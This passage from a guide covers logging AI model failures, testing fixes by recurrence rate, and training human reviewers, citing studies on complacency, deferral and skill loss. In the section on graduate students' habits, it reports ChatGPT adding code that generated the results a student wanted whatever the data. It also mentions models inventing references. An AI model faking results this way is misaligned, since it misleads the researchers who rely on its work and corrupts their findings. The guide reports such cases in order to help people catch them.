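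Rules can also conflict. A researcher might log an unsupported claim and add the rule "cite a source for every claim". A month later, after the model invents a reference, she adds "never cite a paper you haven't opened". If the only relevant paper is behind a paywall, citing it breaks the second rule and leaving the claim uncited breaks the first. The model might drop the claim, cite the unread paper or cite an irrelevant one that it can open. She can resolve the conflict with a third rule, such as "if you can't open the relevant paper, mark the claim as unsupported". Rereading the whole file whenever she adds a rule would reveal many of these conflicts.

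Rules become outdated when the project changes. If the author of the island novel moves the ferry season, a brief that repeats the old dates will cause the mistake it was meant to prevent. Pointing to the story bible is safer than copying from it. Jarmak found a similar problem in her own tools, where the header of an automated review checker no longer gave the correct number of rules. Another of her files stores a fingerprint of its source, so a script can detect when the source has changed. Each rule should also name the log entry behind it, because people will hesitate to delete a rule if they don't know why it was added.

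A lesson drawn from a wrong diagnosis can cause new errors. In Meiklejohn's project, the app had been skipping concerts with no start time, so the fix was to assume a 7 p.m. start. The next evening's concert, due at 7:30, was in the database twice, and the duplicate had no start time, so it went live first. Fans who had signed up for the real concert got no notification. In this case the missing start time was a sign that the entry shouldn't have existed, and the fix only filled in a time.

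Wrong diagnoses do less damage when the lesson is general. In one test, Ouyang and colleagues' model was right only 72.7% of the time about whether it had succeeded, but simulated judgements that were 70% to 90% accurate led to similar results. Advice such as "check the full history" is fairly harmless even if it comes from a task the model misjudged, whereas advice to use a particular label for a particular financial term can be wrong.

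Finally, the model may copy the mistake it was supposed to learn from. In 2025 Zidi Xiong and colleagues reported that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, agents tended to produce a similar output, which allowed errors in the stored examples to spread. Suzgun and colleagues also warn that a faulty method in the notes can affect a group of similar problems. A failure log contains many wrong outputs, so pasting complete entries into a prompt is risky. It is usually enough to include the rule and the corrected version.

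### Testing a fix by its recurrence rate

None of the experiments above measured whether a particular logged error recurred. A user can measure this with the recurrence rate, which is the number of times an error type occurs divided by the number of times it could have occurred. For wrong authors, this is the number of references with wrong authors divided by the number of references the model wrote.

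Suppose the model got the authors wrong in 9 of 60 references before the user added a rule and in 3 of 75 afterwards. The recurrence rate fell from 15% to 4%. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The size of the improvement is much less certain, since the data are compatible with a fall of 1 to 22 percentage points.

The number of references matters as much as the number of errors. If the model had written only 20 references after the change, three errors would still be a 15% error rate, and the rule would seem to have had no effect. The calculation also assumes that the references are independent. If all nine early errors came from one badly scanned bibliography, the evidence that the rule worked is much weaker.

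Even a real fall in failures may have a cause other than the new rule. The company may have updated the model, or the later references may have been easier. People also tend to write a rule after an unusually bad week, and the next week would probably have been better anyway. Logged failures can also fall because a tired reviewer catches fewer errors.

Comparing the result with another type of error helps rule out some of these explanations. Suppose that wrong page numbers, which no new rule covers, fell from 12 in 60 references to 5 in 75 over the same period. Their rate fell by two-thirds, close to the 73% drop for wrong authors, so something other than the rule probably caused most of the improvement in both.

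A better test is to rerun the logged requests on one model, several times with the rule and several times without it, as with the ferry season earlier. Somebody who doesn't know which outputs had the rule then counts the errors. The runs without the rule are necessary because a model often gets a request right on the second try by chance. The test should also include some requests that went well the first time, in case the new rule makes their outputs worse. Repeating the test after a model update shows whether an old rule is still worth keeping.

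Rare errors are hard to test in any of these ways. If a mistake occurs on 5% of occasions, there is a 36% chance that it won't occur on the next twenty, even if the fix is useless. For a rare but serious error, building a mechanical check, if one is possible, is better than waiting for evidence that a written rule works. The user should then count the errors that the check blocks as well as those that escape, because otherwise the model will seem to have improved even if it makes the mistake as often as before.

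### From code to research and prose

These results carry over best to the parts of research and writing, such as references, quotations, units and the dates in a novel, where something outside the model can show that an answer is wrong. A script or a person can then supply the correct answer, as in the labelling test where ACE improved the model. Logged errors of this kind can also be turned into mechanical checks, so it matters less whether the model follows a written rule.

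Judging an argument or a chapter is more like the labelling test without answers. A model that grades its own chapters and stores lessons from them could get steadily worse without any sign of a problem, so a person should approve each lesson before it goes into the file. An editor's correction is good evidence of what that editor wants, even though it doesn't prove that the sentence was bad. Rules drawn from one editor's corrections may therefore still be useful for work that the same editor will judge.

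Suzgun and colleagues also found that notes helped most when the problems had a similar structure. The Game of 24 is an extreme case because one program solves every puzzle. Formatting 200 references is almost as repetitive, but the chapters of a novel vary much more, and a rule that improved a tense scene in chapter 3 may ruin a funny one in chapter 12. None of these experiments fed logged errors back to a model during work on a long manuscript or a literature review, so writers and researchers will have to measure how often errors recur in their own projects.

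## How logged failures are used to train the reviewer

A failure log can also train the person who checks the model's work. She can learn from it which errors to look for and where the model tends to fail, so she can spend more time there. She can also change how she checks if she finds out promptly which errors she missed.

Beyer reports that knowing the likely types of error made them easier to spot and correct before they became embedded in the work. Beyer also predicted a few types before they occurred and caught them when they did. There was no comparison, though, and anyone who has spent 660 hours on a project would probably get better at catching errors even without a list.

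In the most relevant trial of this idea, in 2004, Sara Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* to a workshop, a self-study package or no training, then sent them papers with nine planted major errors. Trained reviewers found roughly 34% of the errors on average, and untrained reviewers found roughly 24%. Six months later, the benefit had disappeared. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection (84% to 92%, compared with 76%). Since every paper was seriously flawed, the trial can't show whether they would also have rejected more good ones.

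### A practice routine built from a log

Rereading the log is probably a poor way to learn from it. In 2006, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read short passages, then either reread them or write down what they remembered. A week later, the students who had written from memory recalled 56% of the material, and those who had reread it recalled 42%. The experiment measured memory, not error detection, but having reviewers judge logged items before they see the answers also produces a score.

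Suppose a log contains fifty errors. For one practice session, a colleague picks ten and mixes them with thirty correct items of the same kinds. Each item comes with the evidence the reviewer would have at the gate, such as the source paper or the story bible. The reviewer decides whether the item is right, notes how sure she is, and then sees the answer and the reason for it. She retries any items she misjudged at the end of the session and again a week later.

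| Item | Answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A real paper listed under the wrong authors | Wrong | Logged error |
| A genuine reference to an obscure journal | Correct | Logged false alarm |
| Nora takes the ferry on 9 November | Wrong | Logged error |
| Nora tells the policeman she has never left the island | Correct, because she is lying | Logged false alarm |

The correct items are essential because without them the reviewer could score 100% by flagging everything. Logged false alarms are especially useful because somebody has already mistaken them for errors.

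After a few sessions, the reviewer will start to remember the specific items. The colleague can replace them with new examples of the same types, such as by giving a different paper the wrong authors. A model can draft these examples, but a person has to confirm the answers, or the practice may teach the reviewer something false. It also helps to tell her that a quarter of the practice items are wrong, so that she doesn't expect the same share in a real draft.

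### More catches or more skill

A higher hit rate after practice doesn't prove that the reviewer has become more skilled. Suppose she takes a test with 20 seeded errors and 80 correct items, practices for a month, and then takes a similar test. The table shows her results on both tests and the result she would have needed on the second test to show a gain in skill. A higher d′ means more skill, and a lower c means she flags items more readily.

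| | Errors caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| After practice | 16 of 20 | 12 of 80 | 1.88 | 0.10 |
| With a real gain in skill | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 2.49 | 0.40 |

The reviewer catches a third more errors but raises three times as many false alarms. Her d′ is still about 1.9, so she has become more suspicious but no better at telling wrong items from correct ones.

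That may still be an improvement. With the error rate and times from the gate example, her new habits save 4.8 minutes per claim instead of 2.9. But her supervisor might have achieved the same result without a month of practice by asking her to flag more. If her skill had improved, she would save 5.7 minutes per claim.

A single test of this size is also imprecise, and the true change in her d′ could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 1.0 to a gain of about 1.0. Each test would need about 130 errors and 530 correct items to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.9 to 2.5. A team could collect that many over several months, but a person working alone can usually do little more than check that her false alarms haven't increased along with her catches.

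### Training people on failures

In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested whether people rely less blindly on an automated aid after seeing it fail. Twenty-four participants ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Everyone heard that the aid could be wrong, but only some saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. That group later looked up significantly more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice. They still didn't check everything, and Bahner and colleagues warn that this training may not be enough to prevent complacency.

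The gain seems to have carried over poorly to other kinds of failure. In a follow-up that year, Bahner, Monika Elepfandt and Manzey exposed people to faults that the aid failed to announce. This made them monitor the system more closely for missed faults, but apparently did not make them more careful about wrong diagnoses. If reviewers respond the same way, practice on invented references won't help them catch misread results, so a practice set should include every serious type of failure in the log.

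Error management training has a better record with unfamiliar tasks. Trainees explore a task with little guidance, make mistakes, and hear that mistakes are a useful part of learning. In 2008 Nina Keith and Michael Frese combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants, most of whom were learning to use software. Trainees outperformed people who learned by other methods by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. They did slightly worse during training (−0.15), but afterwards their advantage was 0.20 on tasks similar to the training and 0.80 on tasks that required a new solution. However, they were learning from their own mistakes, while a reviewer has to find mistakes in somebody else's work. Most of the tests also came soon after training, so they provide little evidence of how long the gain lasts.

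Experiments with current AI tools have been less encouraging. In 2025 Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru had high-school students solve maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. Some of the students first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Students accepted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions overall, and the text did not significantly reduce this. Students who had read it also ignored more of the correct suggestions, so it may have left them worse off.

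A longer course may not be enough either. Also in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Half received correct advice from a language model on six cases. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The physicians who got only correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got some wrong advice scored 73.3%. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped, but bad advice still lowered the scores of physicians who had taken it.

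Training on specific errors has had more effect, at least with pictures. Katie Gray and colleagues (2025) gave people about five minutes of instruction on common mistakes in AI-generated faces, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth. Typical participants identified 51% of fake faces after this instruction, compared with 31% without it. Among people with exceptional face-recognition ability, the rates were 64% and 41%. These rates cover only the fake faces, so they don't show whether people got better at telling fake from real or just called more faces fake. The test also came right after the instruction, so it didn't measure whether the effect lasts. The instruction might also help less with newer image generators, which may not make the same mistakes.

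That last problem also applies to text. A reviewer who has learned to spot one model's habits may have to learn new ones after an update. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed more silent defects after feedback, but both rounds used the same coding agent, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to an updated model.

### Learning where a model is unreliable

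A reviewer can also learn which kinds of work to distrust. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, taught people where an AI was stronger or weaker than they were. The task was to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The AI was right 79% of the time overall, but 90% of the time on images with more than five traffic lights and 62% on those with one to four.

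To design the lessons, Mozannar and colleagues recorded how 25 people judged the images with and without the AI. Software then searched for groups of similar images where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group, for example as clear, uncongested highways at night.

There were ten such groups, with one lesson for each:

1. The participant judged an image from the group and could use the AI's answer.
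2. The participant found out whether both answers were right.
3. The participant saw a description of the group, advice on whether to use the AI there, accuracy figures for people and for the AI, and more images of the same kind.

After the last lesson, participants repeated those they had got wrong, much as in a language-learning app. The practice routine above borrows this step.

Each group in the experiment had 50 people, and each person judged 20 images. Those who used the AI without the lessons were right 77.2% of the time, compared with 82.6% for those who had taken the lessons (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). The trained group also did better than the AI alone. They chose the AI's answer more often than the untrained group did (25.5% of cases compared with 16.5%), so general distrust of the AI can't explain the gain.

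The evidence that the content of the lessons made the difference is weaker. A third group took simpler lessons, with feedback but no descriptions, on image groups found by another method. They scored 80.4%, not significantly better than people who had no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the task can't fully explain the gain, but the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25).

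In a second experiment, people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, and the lessons made no difference (74.4% with them, 75.0% without). The model alone scored 72.9% and people alone 52.8%. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that this gap left little to teach, and that the model's explanations often already showed when an answer was uncertain. Neither experiment tested people again later or on a different kind of task.

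The same research group had found earlier that many people draw the wrong lesson from examples. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), participants answered questions about short passages and could hand any question to a simulated AI, which was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. After each of nine examples, they wrote down a rule about when to trust the AI, and they could reread these rules during the test.

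The taught group scored 58.2 out of 100 for matching the correct answers, and an untaught group scored 57.6. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the taught group, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Still, only 25 of the 50 taught participants wrote accurate rules, for example that the AI was good at a particular topic. Others wrote rules that were too broad, like "AI is good at people" when it was good only at questions about musicians.

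Participants with accurate rules scored 62.8, and the rest of the taught group scored 53.5. The rules may not explain this gap, because people who work out the right rule may simply be more careful. Even the participants with accurate rules often failed to follow them. The lessons left out two of the eleven topics, and the taught group's decisions to hand over a question turned out somewhat worse on those two than on the topics they had studied. The difference was not significant, but there was no sign that the lessons carried over.

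A failure log makes it even easier to draw the wrong lesson, because it leaves out the model's successes. Twelve logged errors in statistics and three in history don't show that the model is worse at statistics if it wrote ten times as much statistics as history. The reviewer needs the recurrence rate for each subject. She should also write down her rule and have someone else test it on a few new cases, since half the people in the 2021 study would have been practising a mistaken rule.

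### What users teach themselves

Most people learn a model's weaknesses by running into them. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) draws on hour-long interviews with 36 graduate students about their use of language models, held between May and September 2025. Thirty-one checked answers outside the model, and 12 compared answers from several models, including one who opened them all side by side. Twenty-two had stopped using models for particular tasks after repeated failures. One of these no longer asked for research papers because sorting through the invented ones took as long as finding real ones.

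These students had in effect worked out where the model was weak, but they relied on memory and on failures they happened to notice. Some of their lessons are sensible, and checking a claim in an outside source is one of the best habits in this field. Comparing models gives weaker evidence because different models often miss the same errors. Viana and colleagues did not test whether any of these habits caught mistakes.

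A failure can also go unnoticed for some time. One doctoral student had already accepted statistical code written with ChatGPT before finding that a graph did not change whatever data went into it. The model had added a function that generated the results the student wanted to see. The student now consults documentation and search engines first and uses the model as a last resort.

### What regular AI use does to unaided skill

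The same student had relied on ChatGPT for so long that they forgot how to set up a data frame, the basic table used in the statistics language R. Twenty of the 36 students named this kind of skill loss as a risk. If the loss is common, people may be losing the skills they need to review AI output while they practise reviewing it.

Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises, but the operator still has to take over when it fails. They add that learners may never acquire the skill. Their paper reviews existing research and has no new data.

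The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI, a large drop for such a short period.

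Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies had almost doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so busier doctors may have missed more adenomas. The patients may also have differed. In the same study, doctors working with AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, which was also a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Loss of unaided skill can't easily explain that drop, which suggests that something else had also changed.

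In a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. The survey is often cited as evidence that AI weakens critical thinking, but it measured how much thinking people said they did, not how well they could have done it unaided. It may also be reasonable to check less when the AI is reliable.

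The evidence from randomised experiments is stronger, but it mostly concerns people learning something new. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but in a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards and the others scored 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code.

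That last result matters most for reviewers, because someone who learns a subject by having a model do the work may be particularly bad at checking that work. It seems sensible for newcomers to do some of a project without AI before they start reviewing it, and for experienced reviewers to do the practice routine without AI.

### Confidence is a poor measure of skill

People can't reliably judge whether their checking has improved. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German campus three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share using AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Each time, participants answered the same four mathematical problems and could use ChatGPT. The hardest problem was to find the most profitable production plan within certain limits.

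| Hardest problem | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the solution was correct | 63.6% | 81.3% | 93.8% |
| Thought they could prove it | 66.7% | 63.6% | 80.0% |
| Gave the correct answer | 50.0% | 46.7% | 47.8% |

Confidence rose sharply while accuracy hardly changed. One table in the paper gives an accuracy of 13.0% for the last wave, but the count of 11 correct answers out of 23 works out to 47.8%.

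Participants' confidence in their general checking ability moved the other way. The share who thought they could check answers to difficult problems was 85.7% in the first wave, 91.4% in the second and 68.1% in the third. Hümmer and colleagues see a growing gap between how much people rely on AI and how well they can verify it. However, the first and last waves had only about twenty answers each, so the decline could easily be due to chance.

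The study is weak evidence that AI use harms skill. Accuracy across all four problems was nearly flat, at 75.0%, 76.1% and 72.3%. The participants changed from wave to wave, and there was no comparison group. The confidence questions were also meant only for people who had used ChatGPT on the problem, so the rows in the table cover different people. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how well people solved problems but did not test whether they could find errors in a wrong solution. They suggest testing this in future with deliberately flawed AI answers, as a seeded-error test does.

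### Has anyone tested a personal failure log?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people practised on their own failure logs and then checked new work. Beyer's account comes closest, but it has no measured hit rate. The other studies show that training can improve detection for a while, and that feedback and examples can help people decide when to rely on a model. None shows that a reviewer who practises on logged errors catches more errors in a real manuscript months later.

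A small team could run such a test. Suppose its log has twelve common types of error. A colleague inserts all twelve into a copy of a draft, along with a few types that have never appeared in the log, and records each reviewer's hits and false alarms. For the next month, each reviewer practises on a different random set of six types. The colleague then repeats the test on a new draft, and again three months later.

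If the reviewers improve only on the types of failure they practised and raise no more false alarms than before, they have probably learned something specific from the log. If they also improve on types they didn't practise, the false alarms can help show whether they have gained a general skill or just become more suspicious. The test three months later would show how often they need to repeat the practice.
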